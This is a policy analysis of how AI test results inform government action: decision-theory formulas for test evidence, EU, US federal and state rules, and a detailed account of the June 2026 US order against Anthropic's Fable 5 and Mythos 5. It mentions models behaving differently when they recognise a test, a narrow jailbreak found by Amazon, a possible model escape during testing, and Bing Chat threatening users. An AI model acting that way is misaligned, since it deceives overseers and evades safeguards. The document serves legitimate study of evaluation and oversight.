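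Barnett and Thiergart were largely right about models acting alone. Researchers have made progress and can now count how often a model misbehaves across 100 scenarios. But a model may act differently when it recognises a test, as Barnett and Thiergart argued in 2024, and AISI could not interpret its most encouraging results for this reason.

### What clean and alarming results justify

A clean result, in which the test finds no dangerous ability, should lower an official's estimate of the danger. The size of the reduction depends on how likely the test was to find the ability if it was there. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability, and d the chance that the test would reveal it. If the test never raises a false alarm, then:

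probability after a clean result = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose that p, the probability before testing that a model has a dangerous capability, is 0.4, and that d is the chance that the test detects the capability if it is present. If d is 0.9, a clean result lowers the probability to about 0.06. If d is 0.5, it falls only to 0.25, and if d is 0.2, only to 0.35. Barnett and Thiergart are right that a clean result from a weak test offers little reassurance, but one from a thorough test is strong evidence that the capability is absent. However, nobody knows d. As Apollo Research pointed out, testers have no principled way to measure how hard they tried. They can at least report how much time, computing power and tool-building went into the test, and how often users later found abilities that their earlier tests had missed.

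A clean result supports a limited claim, for example that testers with certain tools and a certain budget could not get this version of the model to do this task. An official can reasonably rely on that claim for a while, but should ask for a new test when the model or its tools improve. If the test measures how the model behaves rather than what it can do, the official should also ask how often the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested.

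If testers have ruled out cheating, an alarming result is reason enough to treat the ability as real, protect the systems most exposed to it, and quickly test the other steps needed to cause harm. The result alone does not show how likely that harm is.

One bad episode proves even less about a model's propensity to misbehave. Mayne argues in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality* that officials and funders need to know how often a threat would occur, not just that it exists, to decide how much attention it deserves. Mayne thinks frightening demonstrations probably bring in more money for safety research than they misdirect. But if testers keep overstating the danger, officials may stop believing them, even when an alarming result is correct.

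## Laws and standards of proof that link AI tests to decisions

A test result can affect a government's decision only if someone with the power to act receives it and knows what result would justify acting. The EU, the US federal government and several American states now have rules on testing advanced AI models. These rules place most duties on developers and leave officials free to do nothing about a bad result.

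### The EU AI Act

The Act's strictest rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the developer to evaluate such a model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The developer must also reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

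Article 55 does not set a test score that should stop a release. The detail comes from a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which most of the relevant developers have signed. Developers that have not signed must show in some other way that they comply with the article.

A developer that follows the Code divides each risk into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The developer then tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and adds a safety margin in case the testers failed to bring out the model's full ability. It may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model, improve the protections and assess the risk again.

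Before a model's release, the AI Office receives a report with every relevant test result, an explanation of how the developer elicited the model's capabilities, at least five random samples of the model's work from each evaluation, and the reasons for releasing it. The Office must keep trade secrets confidential, so the public sees much less. However, outside evaluators who test a model after its release can publish their findings, and the developer can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

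The Code comes closer than any of the American rules to having test results determine a decision, because developers have agreed not to release a model if they find an unacceptable risk. But the same developer runs the tests, sets the risk tiers and judges what is acceptable. In November 2026 a group of campaigners, researchers and members of the European Parliament complained that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. They want the EU to be able to check claims about test results for itself.

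Article 92 of the EU AI Act already allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model when the developer's information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Office can appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may ask the developer to reduce a systemic risk if that evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The Commission may also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". Oddly, the article sets an explicit standard of evidence only for the milder measure, reducing the risk, and it gives no probability for either. Both articles say what the Commission "may" do, so it can lawfully leave the model alone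 even after an alarming result.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests.

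A request for information is only an early step toward a decision about a model. The Commission prefers to begin with technical discussions and to use its formal powers if those fail, as it explains in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It may have little choice, because the responsible unit had 36 staff in July, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That is about one for each company that received a request. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff by 2030 from Pour Demain, a policy group that campaigns for stronger enforcement. Even if that figure is too high, 36 people could hardly run their own thorough tests on every leading model.

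The Act may also have a gap before release, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. Models can do damage at that stage, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches, according to Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026). Signatories to the Code are expected to manage risks during development too, so the gap matters most for companies that have not signed.

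### Executive Order 14409

The American approach is mostly voluntary. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It requires several agencies to build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out computer attacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

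A developer can ask the government whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners". The government and the developer choose these partners together, and the aim is to let organisations such as power companies or banks strengthen their defences early.

A high score therefore gives defenders a head start, but it doesn't stop the release. The order says it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models. A developer can release a covered model as soon as the 30 days are over, or never submit it.

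Under this design, companies may share more with an agency that can't use the order to block their product, and they can't easily train a model to do well on a secret test. But outsiders can't check whether the NSA has set the threshold sensibly. The benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities, so being able to help somebody make a biological weapon would not make a model count as covered.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that dangerous models could escape review if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if 30 days is too short. It adds that the order provides no new money. The government can still act against a model under other powers, as it did in June 2026, but the order does not specify when a test result should lead to such action.

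### California, New York and Illinois

State laws require developers to disclose more than the federal order does. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

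Illinois has a similar law, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could find that a company had ignored its own framework, which is hard for the public to see.

These duties concern what developers publish and report. A dangerous score in a company's own test is not normally an incident, because nothing has happened yet. A developer could publish a framework, test a model, find a dangerous ability and release the model with weak protections, and no state official would have a duty to respond to the score.

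| Regime | Who tests | Who sees the results | What a bad result can lead to | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developer; AI Office if it chooses | AI Office; the public in part | Protections, restrictions, withdrawal | Developer first, then the Commission |
| Executive Order 14409 | Government, if the developer agrees | Government and developer | Early access for defenders | NSA director on coverage; developer on release |
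| State laws | Developer; auditors in Illinois check compliance from 2028 | The public sees frameworks; states see incident reports | No set action; fines are for breaking the rules | Developer |

### The action threshold

None of these regimes tells an official how likely harm must be before a government should act. Decision theory gives a simple answer. Suppose that delaying a model costs C, and that releasing it now would cause a loss of L with probability p. If the delay would prevent the whole loss, it is the better choice when:

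p × L > C, or p > C / L

The ratio C / L is the action threshold. If a delay costs $50 million (C) and the harm would cost $5 billion (L), the threshold is 1%. The regulator should delay any model with more than a 1% chance of causing that harm, even if it is probably harmless.

Now suppose that 2% of models like this one are dangerous, and that a dangerous model will cause the loss if the developer releases it. With no test, the regulator should delay. A test could change that. The earlier formula for a clean result assumed no false alarms. If the test raises one for a share f of safe models, and d is again its chance of catching a dangerous one, then after a clean result:

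probability of danger = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

With f at 10%, the two tests below lead to different decisions.

| Test | Danger after a clean result | Danger after an alarm | Decision after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 30% of dangerous models | 1.6% | 5.8% | Delay |
| Catches 80% of dangerous models | 0.45% | 14% | Release |

Out of 10,000 such models, 200 are dangerous. The stronger test misses 40 of them and clears 8,820 of the safe ones, so 40 of its 8,860 clean results (0.45%) are wrong. The weaker test misses 140, and 1.6% of its clean results are wrong. That is above the threshold, so this regulator should delay whatever the weaker test's result, and by the earlier value-of-information rule the test has no value. With these numbers, a test has to catch at least about 55% of dangerous models before a clean result can justify a release.

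Even with the stronger test, about 86 of every 100 alarms are false, because safe models are much more common than dangerous ones. A company whose model was among the 86 would have reason to complain. The regulator would still be right to delay all 100 models, since a 14% chance of losing $5 billion is far worse than a certain loss of $50 million.

Under the formula, a regulator that refuses to act until harm is more likely than not has set its threshold at 50%. If the possible loss is $5 billion, that threshold makes sense only if a delay costs $2.5 billion. Someone who thinks the delay would cost $50 million can't consistently demand that much proof.

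The threshold is only as reliable as the estimates of C and L, which a capability evaluation does not provide. If a delay would prevent only half of the expected loss, the threshold doubles to 2%, and even a clean result from the weaker test supports release. If the loss would be $50 billion, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and a clean result from the stronger test is no longer enough. If a delay would instead cost $250 million, the threshold is 5%. The regulator should then release the model by default, but an alarm from either test would justify a delay. A weak test can therefore help a regulator who would otherwise approve a model, even if it is no use to one who would otherwise hold it back.

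Two officials could read the same test report correctly and reach opposite decisions because they disagree about the size of the possible loss. Requiring them to write down their estimates would help. The EU Code asks developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm. One format it accepts is a range of percentages combined with a range of damage in euros, but it also accepts a label such as "moderate", which nobody can compare with the cost of a delay.

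The Code's safety margin allows for uncertainty about d. Developers may look at how accurate similar assessments have been, but the Code doesn't set the size of the margin, so a developer that trusts its tests too much will also choose too small a margin.

### The dispute over high standards of proof

Researchers have mostly argued about standards of proof without such numbers. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that if governments pursue "highly committal policy", the risks it addresses should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They proposed four milestones: a list of the ways AI could cause harm, research on how much risk AI adds in each case, a list of possible policies, and a plan that matches policies to conditions.

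One argument for this view is that a strict rule based on a mistaken fear can impose large costs and may be hard to repeal, and a government that is wrong once will find it harder to act the next time. Measuring the risk that AI adds also guards against blaming a model for help that a criminal could get from a search engine. In the laboratory trial described earlier, for example, AI made much less difference to novices than the computer-based tests suggested.

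*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that waiting for strong evidence can prevent that evidence from appearing. Companies hold much of it and have little reason to publish what makes them look bad. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its chatbot Bing Chat sometimes threatened users in 2023. Lawyers also advise companies not to put known dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the document in court.

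They add that some harms are hard to measure and others have never happened. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times without disaster before it exploded in 1986. Nine successes are weaker evidence of safety than they may seem, because a shuttle with a 28% chance of failure on each flight would still survive nine in a row about one time in 20.

Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' campaigns to delay regulation. They point out that five of Bommasani's co-authors had company ties that the paper did not list. The paper later gained a note that some authors had other affiliations, without naming them. These ties are a good reason to check the paper's argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong. The tobacco comparison also has limits. There was strong evidence by 1965 that smoking caused cancer, whereas in 2024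 nobody had seen an AI model cause a catastrophe, so people who asked for more evidence about AI could be entirely sincere.

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their models, for example by banning a release. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by making them register a model, test it or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, which are cheaper and produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process rules. In February 2025 they judged that the EU had nine of these fully in place, while Britain and the United States each had one, the creation of a government institute to study AI risks.

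The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues reserve their high standard for "highly committal" policies, and they also call for model registration, evaluation and incident reporting, though Casper and colleagues complain that they don't specify what regulators should do. Process rules like these have a low C in the action threshold, so a government needs only a small probability of harm to justify them, and a larger one to justify a ban, which has a high C.

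The probability needed to justify a policy depends on the size of the loss it would prevent as well as on its cost. If a $1 billion policy would prevent a $5 billion loss, the loss must be at least 20% likely to justify the policy. If it would prevent a $100 billion loss, 1% is enough. Requiring a high standard of proof for every costly policy is therefore a mistake, because the possible loss may be even larger than the cost. Casper and colleagues are also too quick to treat limited evidence as a possible reason to postpone substantive rules, because they don't ask how much is at stake.

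Some sceptics reject the calculation. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, argue in *AI Snake Oil* that estimating the probability of a disaster from very advanced AI is not meaningful, because there are no past cases to check the estimate against. The objection is serious because an official could pick whatever probability supports the decision they already prefer. But the official still has to decide, and an official who allows a release is in effect betting that the danger is below the threshold, even if nobody writes down a number. It is often easier to work out the threshold first and then ask whether the danger could plausibly exceed it, because this requires a much less exact estimate.

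Casper and colleagues consider two objections to their 15 process rules. The first is that the rules would burden developers. They answer that the largest companies have already promised to do much of the work, though this is less reassuring for smaller companies. The second is that disclosure would lead to stricter rules later. They reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers, which is a proper use of evidence.

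The harder problem is that officials may not act on the evidence. The US cities had good evidence about their own letters, but usually stopped using the successful new ones. A law could likewise produce hundreds of test reports that lead to no action if no office has the staff to read them or a duty to respond.

Governments have mostly chosen process rules so far. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, arguing that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". The next year he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. Tests have since supplied much of the evidence that politicians said was missing in 2024, at least for computer attacks.

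### What people cite when they write to regulators

Regulators also hear about evidence from the people they might regulate. When a US federal agency proposes a rule or asks for information, anyone can submit a comment. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) examines what those comments cite. If AI companies were overwhelming agencies with technical evidence that nobody else could match, the pattern should appear in those citations.

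The researchers found 40 federal consultations about AI, from 10 agencies, that had led to some government response. They started with 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing very short ones, duplicates from mass campaigns and files they couldn't read. An AI model then picked out the citations. On a sample the researchers had labelled by hand, it found about 90% of the sentences that cited something, and about 82% of the sentences it picked out did cite something.

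Businesses cited less in their comments than universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations did, and only individuals cited less than businesses. A business comment of typical length contained about 4 citations, while a university comment of the same length contained nearly 10. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites.

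Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little sign that companies capture regulators through superior information. They also think the low citation rates are hard to reconcile with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy. The first conclusion is better supported. The "website" category can cover anything from a news story to a detailed technical report, and might well include a developer's account of its own model tests. A company could therefore supply important evidence about dangerous capabilities and still seem to cite very little research.

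About 56% of the 779 organisations cited their own work at least once, so businesses were not unusual in doing so. But 38 organisations, including universities and civil society groups, accounted for 55% of all such citations. When businesses cited their own research papers, 64% of the citations were to preprints, which other scientists have not yet formally reviewed, though this figure is based on only 117 citations. Across all organisations, preprints made up 42% of citations to research, probably because AI changes faster than journals publish.

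A regulator can't wait for peer review if a model will be out of date by then, but it could ask whether anyone outside the company has repeated the test. An agency that judged evidence only by whether a journal had published it would reject some good evidence and might trust results about models that no longer matter.

The researchers could not tell whether any of these citations changed a decision, partly because many of the consultations have not produced a rule. They cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules on all subjects, issued between 2017 and 2023. When an agency cited a public comment, it made no related change to the binding text about two thirds of the time. An agency may have good reasons to reject a comment, so this doesn't prove it ignored the evidence. But Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to build a record that will stand up in court, and regulators could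 cite AI tests for the same reason.

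## What governments have done with AI test results

The research on policy trials mostly concerns letters, schools and cash payments, but it suggests how officials will treat tests of AI models. Four predictions follow from it:

- Existing decision routes matter more than rigour. US cities mostly kept changes to messages they already sent and dropped new messages, and the strength of the result made less difference. An AI test should therefore lead to action mainly where an office already has a decision to make and the power to make it.
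- Alarm opens short windows. A frightening event should get officials to act within days, probably on a proposal that somebody had ready, and their interest should soon fade.
- Trusted messengers outweigh reports. Findings spread further at the World Bank when senior staff received them, so a call from somebody an official trusts should do more than a thorough report from a stranger.
- Embedded units gain influence but depend on patrons. A testing unit close to ministers should matter more than a distant one, until its patron leaves or loses interest.

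The first prediction would be wrong if careful tests regularly led governments to set up new procedures, and the third if officials usually followed their own testers over the people who phoned them. The best-documented case for checking these predictions is the June 2026 order, in which the US government first acted to limit the release of an advanced AI model.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

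Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and it sent questions about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software.

Security officials were already uneasy about Glasswing. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

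Accounts differ on whether the government tried to stop the launch. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had given officials the launch date several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). An administration official said the government had asked for a delay and Anthropic had declined (Uren, *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence*, 2026).

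Amazon's researchers then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic about it. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the threat to the financial system. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

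On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to Axios's source at the company. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring government approval before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and the rule also covered its foreign employees. By about 10 p.m. the company had shut off both models for everyone.

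Anthropic complied but objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the letter gave no details of the danger, and that officials had described only a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that applying this standard to every company would essentially halt the release of new models. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process "grounded in technical facts".

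Anthropic's engineers went to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. Lutnick let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, as Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding work more often. The company had also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

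### What the testers had found

Officials could draw on much more evidence than Amazon's report. In April, AISI had shown that Mythos Preview, the predecessor of these models, could take over a simulated company network. Before the June launch, the US government, AISI and several private organisations tried to break through Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says these testers and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities at once.

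It is unclear how much of this testing AISI did. Uren credits the institute with more than 1,000 hours, but IT Pro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5* quotes Anthropic as saying those hours came from a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that Anthropic's published account of the two models does list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI.

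CAISI seems to have run its own tests of the model a few days before Anthropic took it offline. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, reportedly either briefed officials on what the model could do or was briefed on it. Transformer concludes that these evaluations had little influence on the order, even though CAISI is part of the department that issued the order.

Amazon's finding was modest by comparison. Its researchers got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the same work to other models. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models tested on the exploit could write it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told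 Axios that the researchers had asked only the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask.

The government's order has a reasonable defense. A small gap in the safeguards of a very capable model may matter more than the same gap in a weak one, since a better attacker might widen it. An administration official said other models were not national security threats because they did not reach the level of Mythos. If this was the government's reasoning, the order depended partly on capability evaluations, which had shown how much the safeguards had to protect.

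But a narrow jailbreak is weak evidence that the safeguards were failing. Anthropic had said at launch that it expected some jailbreaks. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a model's safeguards are weak, and that researchers would find a narrow jailbreak within a week in 99% of models with weak safeguards and 90% of models with strong ones. Finding one should raise the official's estimate from 10% to only about 11%. If researchers would find a universal jailbreak in half of the models with weak safeguards and 2% of those with strong ones, finding one should raise the estimate to about 74%.

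If the possible loss was large enough, an official could have good reason to act on an 11% chance, but that official should already have wanted to stop the launch at 10%, before Amazon called.

### Alarm, company statements and the quarrel

Anthropic's statements and actions had also prepared officials to act. The company had said repeatedly that Mythos-class models were too good at hacking for general release, so officials who had never read a test report would have known that it considered the models dangerous. Then, two months after introducing the first of these models to a limited group, it sold a restricted version to the public. Uren advises Anthropic to stop talking about how dangerous its models are, and doubts that any amount of data would have swayed this administration.

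Anthropic was also in a long quarrel with the Pentagon, which wanted the right to use its models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When the talks failed, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, and the administration told all federal agencies to stop using the company's models.

The quarrel with Anthropic can't be the whole explanation, because the government also intervened with its rival OpenAI. On 24 June Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government had asked the company to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of trusted partners first. Officials would approve access "customer by customer" during this preview. The request came out of talks with the White House offices of the national cyber director and the president's science adviser, as Stan (2026) reports in *The US government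 asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. OpenAI agreed, though Altman said publicly that the process was not "optimal".

The administration made a request to OpenAI but gave Anthropic an order backed by criminal penalties. Hostility to Anthropic may explain some of that difference, but so may Anthropic's refusal to withdraw its model voluntarily before the letter came. The administration may also have approached OpenAI partly to avoid appearing to single out one company. Jassy had told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, which would have justified a broader response from the start.

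Amazon's report probably determined when the government acted, but the NSA was already asking for export controls, so the order might have come within weeks anyway. The report probably would not have had the same effect if it had concerned a company on good terms with the White House, or a model that nobody had described as dangerous.

### How the order fits the first three predictions

The Commerce Department already had the legal power to control exports and staff who used that power, but it had no procedure for weighing a safeguard test. So officials treated a possible cyber danger as an export problem. This was a poor fit, because the letter restricted only foreigners and an American criminal could misuse Fable 5 just as easily. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", since nobody had designed those powers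 for publicly available AI.

City departments that lacked a routine for sending a message usually sent nothing, but the White House stretched an old power to cover a new problem in about a day. Less than two weeks later, it made a request to OpenAI without relying on any formal procedure. Senior officials facing what they see as an urgent threat can improvise in ways that parking office staff can't, so established procedures may explain how governments act on AI better than whether they act.

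The prediction about windows fits these events better. The NSA had a proposal ready, Jassy's call brought urgent attention, and officials who distrusted Anthropic supplied the political support. During the 18 days the export controls were in force, the House Science Committee advanced a bill to give CAISI a permanent basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The window was too short for a large new budget. A broader draft would have authorised $100 million for the centre, but a House spending rule limited the committee's bill to $20 million.

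Official interest continued afterwards, although the prediction implies it should have disappeared. On 9 October the president's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. New incidents had occurred by then, so this could be one long window or several short ones, and the prediction is too vague to tell us which.

Jassy looks like the ideal trusted messenger. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so his warning hurt his own company's interests, which made it more believable. Anthropic itself failed to persuade officials with technical arguments that Friday. In the later talks, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, stayed in the background while another co-founder, Tom Brown, met Lutnick. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that this reduced friction.

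But Jassy was passing on a test result, so the case does not show that a messenger matters more than evidence. That would require knowing what would have happened if an unknown researcher had sent the Treasury the same report, or if Jassy had called without a report.

In the same episode, however, a government test may have affected a decision. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Lutnick waited for that opinion before lifting the controls, the test helped determine when hundreds of millions of people got the model back. But the only account of CAISI's view comes from Anthropic. Bessent and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, were also pressing the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access, so a good test result may have been little more than a convenient reason to do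 it.

### AISI and CAISI compared

The two government testers do similar work, and neither can block a release. They differ mainly in their funding and their relations with the people in power.

| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | About $80–90 million | About $15 million, including a temporary loan |
| Staff | More than three times CAISI's | Small, but with strong technical skills |
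| Access to models | Voluntary; interrupted in September 2026 | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| Public reports | Publishes many of its results | None since June 2026 |
| Links to decision-makers | Its technology chief advises the prime minister | Part of the Commerce Department; staff report informally to the White House |

Published comparisons of CAISI's and AISI's budgets differ because they count CAISI's money differently. ABC News counts only CAISI's regular $10 million and puts its budget at an eighth of AISI's. Transformer adds half of a $10 million loan that CAISI is spending over two years, and says AISI has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply roughly the same budget for AISI.

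In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because he had worked at Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, and by August members of Congress were asking why. The government has not published its August testing framework either.

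Fall, who replaced Burns, resigned in July after three months. The director of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the national cyber director and the president's science adviser (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026).

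That move could help CAISI. The same two White House offices made the request about GPT-5.6, so CAISI's staff might now be present when such decisions are discussed. Some observers told ABC News that the move could bring CAISI more prominence and money. Critics fear that officials will soften or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. Both could happen, and outsiders would struggle to notice such interference without published reports.

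Transformer judges that AISI has more influence in its government than CAISI has in its own. It cites AISI's work with other agencies and the position of Jade Leung, who is AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. This fits the prediction that units need patrons, but AISI also has far more money, and a richer unit can do more useful work whoever supports it. The article argues for strengthening CAISI, so its author had reason to stress the contrast.

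In June, CAISI had only a minor part in the order even though it was inside the department that signed it, which shows that being in the right department is not enough to influence a decision. As far as outsiders can tell, the people who mattered were those the president listened to, and Lutnick, who signed the order, seems to have been one of the less influential among them.

### The dispute over AISI's access

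In September the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them, and a British official confirmed the request (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute.

A senior American official gave two reasons. The government wanted to secure its own systems before companies shared a model with partners, and this had been its policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". The first reason is sensible, because a model that finds software flaws is dangerous to anyone who hasn't fixed them yet. The second is hard to reconcile with events in June. Ticong points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that AISI could test Mythos 5, even though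 that model too was open only to selected American organisations for a time.

The White House dropped the request within about three weeks. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the reversal followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*). AISI eventually tested Mythos 5.1, one of the models in its simulated attacks on outsiders.

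So AISI, which had the stronger record of published tests, lost early access because of a decision in another country and got it back with a minister's help. This is good evidence for the fourth prediction, though AISI's need for the goodwill of two governments complicates the case. AISI's skill may still have mattered. A minister has a better case for restoring access to testers who find flaws that other agencies miss, and American companies benefit when somebody finds those flaws before release. It is unclear from the available accounts which arguments Narayan used.

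Even a short interruption can delay a test until it is too late to inform the release decision. If AISI receives a model only after its release, it can still warn the public, but its findings can't change the safeguards that customers first receive.

### What Britain did with AISI's results

In April, AISI followed its evaluation of Mythos Preview with guidance on how organisations could prepare for such models, issued jointly with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's main adviser on computer security. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates the use of personal data, also published practical steps, according to Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). Both were advice from bodies that already had an advisory role, as the first prediction would suggest.

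Meanwhile, AISI's findings became more worrying. In November 2025 it estimated that the cyber abilities of AI models were doubling every eight months. By February it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that trend, as The Decoder reports in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

A more binding response came in October, when the press reported that Narayan would announce changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Companies that run critical infrastructure would face tighter rules on reporting security breaches that involve AI. The government also planned to use advanced AI to defend its own departments and to give businesses more help. The bill was already before Parliament, so ministers only had to amend it.

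AISI can't be credited with all of this. The announcement came six months after the Mythos Preview results. In between, the heads of Britain's three main intelligence agencies had reportedly warned ministers about AI attacks, and several AI models had misbehaved publicly. Early drafts of the amendments, or the advice ministers received with them, might show whether AISI's tests affected the wording.

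None of these measures restricts a model, but ministers may still have taken the tests into account. Britain has limited power over American developers, and open-weight models soon catch up with closed ones, so better defences may do more for British companies than trying to hold back one product. AISI's results arguably supported the choice to focus on defences.

### DeepSeek and federal purchasing

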